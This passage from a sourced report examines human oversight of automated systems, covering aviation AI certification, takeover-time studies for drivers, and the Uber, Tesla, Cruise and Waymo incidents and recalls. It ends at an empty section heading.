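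The FAA also thinks the draft of ED-324 pays too much attention to how a company develops a network and too little to the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, and how much a slight change in the input changes the output, and then show that the system on the aircraft meets them. For the runway camera, this would put more weight on the tests than on the training records. Both are useful, because a good process can still produce a bad network, while test results are only as good as the images used, and a reviewer needs the development records to judge those images.

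American methods are not settled either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. If European and American regulators set different requirements, companies may have to certify the same system twice.

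### How the AI Act's duty of oversight reaches aircraft

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

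Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, because the Act leaves products with their own certification regime largely to that regime. Article 108 amended the EU's main aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. That wording gives EASA and the Commission some freedom to adapt the duty to a cockpit or a control room. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* sets EASA's ethics objectives beside the articles of the Act. One of those objectives covers the risk that people lose their skills.

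The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* explains that high-risk duties for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The law made only a technical correction to the aviation article, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Aircraft makers can't rely on the August 2028 date, because the duty of oversight takes effect for aircraft through the aviation rules, once the Commission has adopted them and they apply.

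### Whether a legal duty of oversight adds safety

The main reason to keep human oversight as a legal duty is that clear displays, training and enough staff are expensive, and a company confident in its software will be tempted to save on them. People also sometimes catch what the designers missed, like the Lion Air crew who found the cutout switches the day before the crash. A legal duty also makes it clear that somebody has to answer for the result, which matters to the pilots' association.

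The objection is that a person without enough time is an overseer in name only. This can be worse than having no overseer if the maker counts on that person in its safety assessment, as Boeing did with MCAS. A rule that always requires a person may encourage the same mistake, because every maker would then have someone to count on in its assessment.

With the runway camera, the same pilot, display and legal duty would provide far weaker protection in fog than in clear weather. In clear weather, the pilot can compare the outline with the view through the window for two minutes and will probably notice if it drifts to a taxiway. If the maker extended the system to fog, the runway might come into view only at 200 feet. An aircraft that covers the three miles in two minutes would then be about 25 seconds from the ground on a normal approach path. In that time, the pilot would have to see the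 runway, realise that the outline is wrong and decide to climb away, after trusting it all the way down.

EASA agrees that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. Article 14 also allows for this, because it requires *effective* oversight. It seems better to keep the duty but give the maker no credit for a human response until it has measured that response with ordinary pilots and all the alerts a real failure would bring. If people prove too slow, the maker would need a technical safeguard or a smaller operating domain. In the example, that means an independent position check that works in fog, or no approval for fog.

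## Drivers who must take back control

Boeing relied on an assumed response time for pilots, but researchers have measured how quickly drivers take back control in well over a hundred experiments, mostly in simulators. The average driver takes two or three seconds. Some take nearly ten times as long, and a carmaker that relies on drivers has to plan for the slow ones too.

### Level 2 and Level 3

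SAE International, the engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, watching the road throughout and stepping in whenever something goes wrong. At Level 3, the driver is a fallback, who may look away and do something else while the car is in conditions it was designed to handle, but must take over when the car signals. Driverless taxis are at Level 4, where the car needs no driver in the conditions it was designed to handle.

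The level describes what the driver has to do, so a higher level doesn't mean a more capable car. A Level 2 system may steer through city streets that a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams could not handle.

At Level 2, the car may never issue a takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers initiate many Level 2 takeovers themselves, so there is no request from which to measure a response. Warnings that do come may be too late to use. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that had reached the limits of their steering systems warned the driver only about half a second before they left the lane.

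### How long a takeover takes

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions, with and without another task to distract them. At random intervals, the simulator prompted them to take over, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and about 800 metres, or half a mile, in the longest. Drivers were slower when they had another task, and their times varied more.

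In an earlier experiment, reported in *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees ride at 120 km/h in a simulator while doing a visual task, half of them on a handheld tablet. A car ahead changed lanes and revealed a crash blocking the road. At the same moment, the system asked the driver to take over, either five or seven seconds before the car would hit it. Drivers given five seconds first braked or steered after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds did so after 2.9. Of the two extra seconds, drivers used 0.8 to decide and had 1.2 left to carry out the manoeuvre.

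Drivers who reacted quickly did not always react well. Those with five seconds' warning braked more than those with seven, and some stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Even with seven seconds' warning, drivers braked and swerved about three times as hard as people who had been driving by hand when they came upon the same crash. The groups were small (28 drivers remained in the automated conditions), but the two extra seconds did not make up for having looked away.

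The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 studies and 520 average or median takeover times. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The paper also compares conditions within the same experiments to estimate how much each one changed the time.

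| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Second takeover in an experiment | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

Age had no consistent effect, but practice had a large one. This is a problem for the field because most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, while a driver who hasn't had to intervene for months is more like someone on a first trial.

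The longest times also may not show how quickly drivers can take over. The average of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown, and they used some of it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between being able to take over quickly and having a reason to. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, report a difference of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds between the median times with and without time pressure. So the driver who took 25.7 seconds might have been much faster in an emergency, though that experiment doesn't show how much faster.

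### Taking over in time and taking over well

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and distinguishes between the time a driver needs to take over, the time the car gives, and the result. Studies usually measure the time needed up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10 percent of its travel. At that point the driver has only begun to act, and can still crash despite taking over within the time the car gives. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* (Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds the braking time, up to the moment when the driver needs no further braking to avoid a collision.

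In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take back control, and the time budgets that researchers recommended gave them another six. But if the warning comes long before drivers can see any reason for it, they may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and then add a buffer. The idea is sensible, but it requires good predictions for the drivers who behave least like the average.

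A car that gives its driver ten seconds fails in the cases that take longer than ten, and the average says little about how many there are. Takeover times are skewed, with many near the average and a few that are very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If m is the average and s the standard deviation, the share of takeovers longer than ten seconds is

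P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ((ln 10 − μ)/σ), with σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. In one experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. The first row below uses their figures, and the others change one of them.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Longer than ten seconds |
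|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | About 1 in 80 |
| Average one second shorter | 3.33 s | 1.84 s | About 1 in 120 |
| Half the spread | 4.33 s | 0.92 s | About 1 in 46,000 |

Halving the spread in response times almost removes the problem, whereas making everyone a second faster barely helps. The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, and small experiments can't confirm them that far from the average. The figures also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and warn against using their own averages to set a safe time budget.

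### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems in Europe and many other countries. According to *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, these systems may operate only on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised this to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves when they have to stop.

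When the car asks the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds. If the driver has still not responded, it slows down and stops with its hazard lights on, a "minimum risk manoeuvre" in the regulation's terms. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds, according to *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026).

Ten seconds looks generous compared with the average takeover times, but it is too short for some drivers in the range that Eriksson and Stanton found. After ten seconds the car stops waiting for the driver, having travelled about 360 metres at 130 km/h. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, about the most the regulation intends for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop. It would therefore have stopped before a driver who took 25.7 seconds took back control.

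This makes the rule much safer than a ten-second deadline alone, because the car's last fallback is to stop rather than rely on the driver. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop in time, which at 130 km/h means more than 500 metres ahead. If something suddenly blocks the road, there may not be ten seconds, so the car has to brake or swerve on its own. The weak point is that a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it, which is why the faster systems must be able to change lanes.

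The regulation also does little about drivers who respond promptly and then drive badly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving. In their own experiment, eight professional driving assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. Most kept watching the traffic, although Level 3 would have let them look away, and the group took control 43 times without being asked. Experts who talk aloud to a researcher are not typical drivers, but these assessors evidently wanted to be prepared for a takeover request.

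### Watching without stepping in

A second BMW simulator experiment gives reason to doubt that Level 2 drivers, who are already watching the road, need less time to take back control. *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues) describes a test in which drivers were asked to monitor the car as it approached a possible hazard, such as a person standing by a broken-down vehicle. Two seconds after the request, with four seconds left to respond, the person stepped into the lane. Drivers who were only watching did nothing in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 2 of 20 for those who also had their hands on the wheel. Every driver in the comparison group, which drove manually throughout, changed lanes. Some of the drivers who did nothing had expected the automation to deal with the hazard.

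The difference between the two groups of watchers could be due to chance, but the failure to act is hard to dismiss because these people had been told to pay attention only moments before. By contrast, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had been supervising it for most of an evening.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to develop driverless taxis struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. One employee was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The times below come from the NTSB's final report of 2019.

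| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other" |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
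| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle, fully in its path, and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; the software sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |

The car detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for people who cross away from a crossing.

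Engineers had programmed the one-second delay as a fixed rule because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard unnecessarily. When the software detected an emergency, it waited a second so that it could check the danger or the operator could act. If a collision was by then unavoidable, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Braking at 0.7 g for the last 1.2 seconds would have meant hitting Herzberg at roughly 25 mph instead of 39. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

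This left the operator as the only protection in that second, but she had been watching a television programme on her phone. Her eyes were off the road for about a third of the whole trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and took hold of the wheel just before it. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g stops in about 190 feet, so a driver who saw Herzberg three seconds before impact could have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

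The National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the recordings from inside its cars, which would have shown whether operators were using their phones. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. That division of blame is legally understandable, but it does not help the next operator stay alert, and their attention will fade on a quiet road much as people's did in the laboratory studies Bainbridge cited.

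### Tesla's crashes and the recall

Tesla has sold Level 2 automation to the public on a far larger scale. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies heavily on learned components, also handles junctions and city streets. Both require the driver to watch the road all the time.

In April 2024, NHTSA published its analysis of 956 reported Tesla crashes up to August 2023. It set aside about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to deal with, and 14 people died. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for ten or more. Most drivers in the takeover experiments reacted well within five seconds, but they were responding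 to a warning, while the Tesla drivers had to notice the hazard themselves.

Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention mainly by sensing slight force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. NHTSA judged this check too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, and said the name "Autopilot" could lead people to expect too much of it.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software over the air. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and could suspend the driver-assistance feature for people who repeatedly ignored the alerts. Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, after 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Part of the remedy was optional and could be reversed by the driver, which is a weakness because the drivers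 who most need reminders are the most likely to turn them off.

The agency has also investigated Full Self-Driving. In October 2024, it opened an inquiry into crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it moved this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers cars that ran red lights or turned into the wrong lane. In these cases the driver may have a second or less to intervene after realising that the car is about to do something illegal. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States.

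### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the car's automatic speed control, and had admitted he wasn't looking. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for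 and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's argument about the accelerator has some merit, because no software can brake for a driver who is overriding it. But it doesn't address the complaint about where Autosteer could be used. Tesla's manual recommended Autosteer for motorways, and the company could have blocked it on a road with a T-junction, whatever the driver was doing.

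### Tesla's safety comparison

Tesla says its system makes driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology, one per 993,000 miles driven in its cars without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles.

These figures compare different kinds of driving. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car crashes once in 4 million miles on motorways and once in 1 million elsewhere, with or without Autopilot. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of other miles are on motorways, the figures would be one crash per 3.5 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.3 million without. Autopilot would look 2.7 times as safe even though it made no difference to safety.

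The comparison with the US average has a further problem. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint went off, and NHTSA noted in 2024 that only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag. The average American car is also older than the average Tesla. Then there are the drivers, who may switch the system off when a situation becomes difficult, so that the hardest miles count as manual ones. (Tesla does count a crash against Autopilot if the driver switched it off within the last five seconds.)

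None of this shows that the system makes driving more dangerous. Road type alone may not account for a sixfold difference, and a tired driver may well be safer with help. To compare similar driving with and without the system, others would need Tesla to publish crashes and miles by road type and car age, along with the severity of the crashes.

### Level 3 cars still on sale

Few Level 3 cars reached private buyers. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan from 2021, with a system that could drive in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz sold its Drive Pilot on the S-Class and the electric EQS in Germany, and later in California and Nevada. BMW offered a similar system on the 7 Series in Germany.

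Mercedes left Drive Pilot off the revised S-Class in January 2026 because demand was low and the system was expensive, and German press reports said BMW would do the same with its revised 7 Series. If both companies kept to these decisions, private buyers in Europe and the United States have almost no Level 3 cars to choose from beyond remaining stock and used cars. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only for fleets on set roads. The Changan model is limited to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and the Arcfox model to 80 km/h in Beijing.

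Level 2 systems cost less to build, because the driver stays responsible and the maker doesn't have to guarantee ten seconds of safe driving after asking the driver to take over. They also work on more roads and at higher speeds. Buyers have therefore ended up with cars that do more of the driving but may not warn them before they have to take over.

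## Waymo's driverless cars and their remote staff

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so the car must handle problems itself. Waymo's cars, which rely heavily on learned components, can ask a person for advice over the mobile network, but that person does not steer or brake. Safety therefore doesn't depend on a driver who may be slow or distracted. The cars have still passed school buses and driven into roadworks, sometimes after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it. However, the company's figures show far fewer injuries than human drivers cause.

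### Continue, stop or ask

When the software is uncertain, the car can carry on, stop, or send a request to a remote worker. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a typical request, in which a car reaches roadworks with an unusual pattern of cones and sends a question about which lane they close. The worker can watch and rewind live video from the car and see a 3D picture of what it has detected. The worker answers the question, tells the car which lane to use or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path. The car checks the advice against its own sensors and may reject it. If the car still can't continue, roadside staff fetch it.

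Waymo said in a February letter to Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) that remote workers don't watch the cars continuously, and that the cars resolve most of their requests for help before anyone answers. Waymo also has a tool that lets a worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody had used it outside training when Waymo wrote the letter. Tesla's remote staff have more control, because they may drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

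Waymo says its software is always in charge of the driving. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from doing all of it. He has a point, since a remote worker who proposes a path has made part of a driving decision, even if the car steers.

Stopping is the usual fallback, but it can also cause harm, as it did in a crash involving Waymo's former rival Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, which is often the right thing to do after a minor collision. The woman was still under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said,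 the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### Why remote help is limited

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median delay between a car and a remote worker as 150 milliseconds each way for workers in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 30 to 50 feet. If the worker also takes five seconds to look at the scene, the car travels another 480 feet, and the advice may concern a place it has already passed. Waymo says that remote help is not designed for avoiding collisions. It suits a car that is stationary or moving slowly.

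*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) criticises the industry's arrangements. The senator's staff found no federal standard for an acceptable delay, and noted that Waymo's overseas workers need a local driving licence but not an American one. All seven companies they asked refused to say how often their cars get help. Waymo had argued that the number of requests is uninformative because the car often resolves its own question. That is a good reason not to count every request as a failure, but the number of times that advice changed what a car did would still show how far the safety record depends on people.

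Remote workers also lack context. They join for a few seconds, without having seen the car's approach, and have mainly the camera views and the car's request to go on. Unlike the plant operators Bainbridge described, who did so before a shift, they can't get a feel for the situation beforehand.

Waymo may also have too few remote workers. In February 2026, it had about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This is enough if the cars need help at different times, but a single event can cause hundreds of them to request it at once.

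On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so fast that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road. The company suspended the service. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026), from the news aggregator Head Topics, a weak source, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes.

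A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can grow. If each request takes a worker 30 seconds, 70 workers can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once every five minutes, 200 requests arrive a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait more than four minutes. The power cut was a common cause of failure, like the bad flight plan that stopped both NATS computers, and it also disabled part of the fallback by overloading the remote workers.

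### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and said similar incidents had probably occurred, given how far the fleet drives (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the Atlanta incident an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. That is a strange description, since Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week.

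The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and cited Waymo 20 times between the start of the school year and 1 December. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

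Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. The district had already issued more than 12, so there was probably another cause too.

The violations continued. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January, the total had reached 24 violations.

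Human drivers break this law far more often in total. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, an assistant police chief said that the district had cited more than 7,000 vehicles, but that about 98 percent of people cited once were not cited again. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a fleet of taxis meets many more buses than one driver does. A fair test would compare violations per bus encountered, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

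One of the 24 violations involved a remote worker. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody was hurt.

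The senator's staff wondered whether a slow connection had misled the worker or whether the worker lacked an American licence. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake, but distance seems an unlikely cause, because the car was stationary and the worker was in the United States. The car asked for help because it could not tell whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer, despite Waymo's assurance that a car can reject bad advice.

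In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the 2025 recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and the agency is examining why most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that examined the filing.

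Incidents continued after the update, so it did not end the problem. It may still have reduced the number of incidents per car, since the fleet was growing. Waymo's reply is encouraging, but the period since March includes the summer holiday, when fewer school buses run. Many of the citations also come from districts with cameras on their buses, so violations elsewhere may have gone unrecorded.

### The child in Santa Monica

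On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) at first reported that she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later found that she had got out of a car queuing at a junction and crossed in front of it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Unlike Cruise's car, which had failed to wait, the Waymo car stayed where it was while a remote worker called the emergency services, and moved to the kerb only later, on the worker's instructions.

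According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This would be a real benefit, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the comparison assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 mph.

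Braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. On Waymo's figures, that amount was at least

17² − 6² = 253,

and the square root of 253 is about 16. A car that braked equally hard from the same point at just under 16 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her. The figures are approximate, but they show how much can depend on one mile an hour. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street beside a school, which is a different question from how quickly it reacted.

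### Roadworks and the motorway ban

Waymo began offering rides on motorways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is that the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company stopped motorway rides, changed the software in 3,871 cars and began to resume service on 25 June.

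On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had followed corrective action for those in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo suspended motorway rides in every market the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).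 City streets are not affected. On 19 November the company filed two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

The table lists these recalls and one for flooded roads, which comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

| Recall | What the car might do | Result of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stop, then drive on to avoid blocking the bus | More violations, but none cited since March 2026, according to Waymo |
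| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slow down on a fast road but not stop | Interim remedy in all affected cars |
| Motorway roadworks, June 2026 | Drive into them at speed | Three cars entered a closure in November |
| Closed motorway lanes, November 2026 | Enter one and keep driving | Waymo still working on it |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | Respond wrongly to their signals | Update finished on 6 November |

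In the school-bus and roadworks cases, the software weighed one sensible aim against another and got the balance wrong. Staying out of a bus's way is normally considerate, and avoiding hazards on a motorway is essential. Engineers can't remove either aim, so they have to change how much weight the software gives each one without causing a new mistake elsewhere.

Motorways also make all the car's options worse. Continuing into roadworks endangers the people working there, stopping in a fast lane endangers people in the vehicles behind, and at 65 mph the car has little time to ask remote staff. The remedy in June gave those staff more ways to help a car that had already entered roadworks, but the workers on the road would still depend on the car to recognise the closure in time.

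### The crash statistics

Waymo bases its case for its cars on how often they crash compared with human drivers. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company reported 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over its first 127 million driverless miles. According to Potter, by November 2026 it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone. Potter gives no mileage or margin of error for these figures.

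Waymo's researchers published a more detailed comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. They used federally required crash reports to calculate Waymo's crash rates, then compared them with those of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with a reported injury were 96 percent less common. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 87 to 99 percent.

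Serious crashes are rarer, so the uncertainty is larger. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had two, a reduction of 95 percent. With so few crashes, the underlying average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, a reduction of 82 to 99 percent. That would still be a very good result, but an announcement that gives only the 95 percent figure overstates its precision.

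The human benchmark is an estimate, because many minor crashes never reach the police and researchers have to adjust for that. It also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars. Beating it benefits the public, since those drivers are on the road, but someone who would otherwise ride in a new car with a careful driver may gain less. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, made a tougher comparison in a study with Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. It estimated 90 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers of recent models. This supports Waymo's result with a different kind of data, although Waymo staff took part in both studies.

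The crash reports are public, so other researchers can check some of the figures. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) used federal data to show that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

The comparison also covers only crashes, so it leaves out cars that pass a school bus, block an ambulance or drive through roadworks without hitting anything. It contains little evidence about motorways, so a passenger can't rely on it to choose between a Waymo and a human driver for a motorway trip. NHTSA reported that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, so it would have reached 127 million by about October, the month before public motorway rides began.

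### What the mileage can show about deaths

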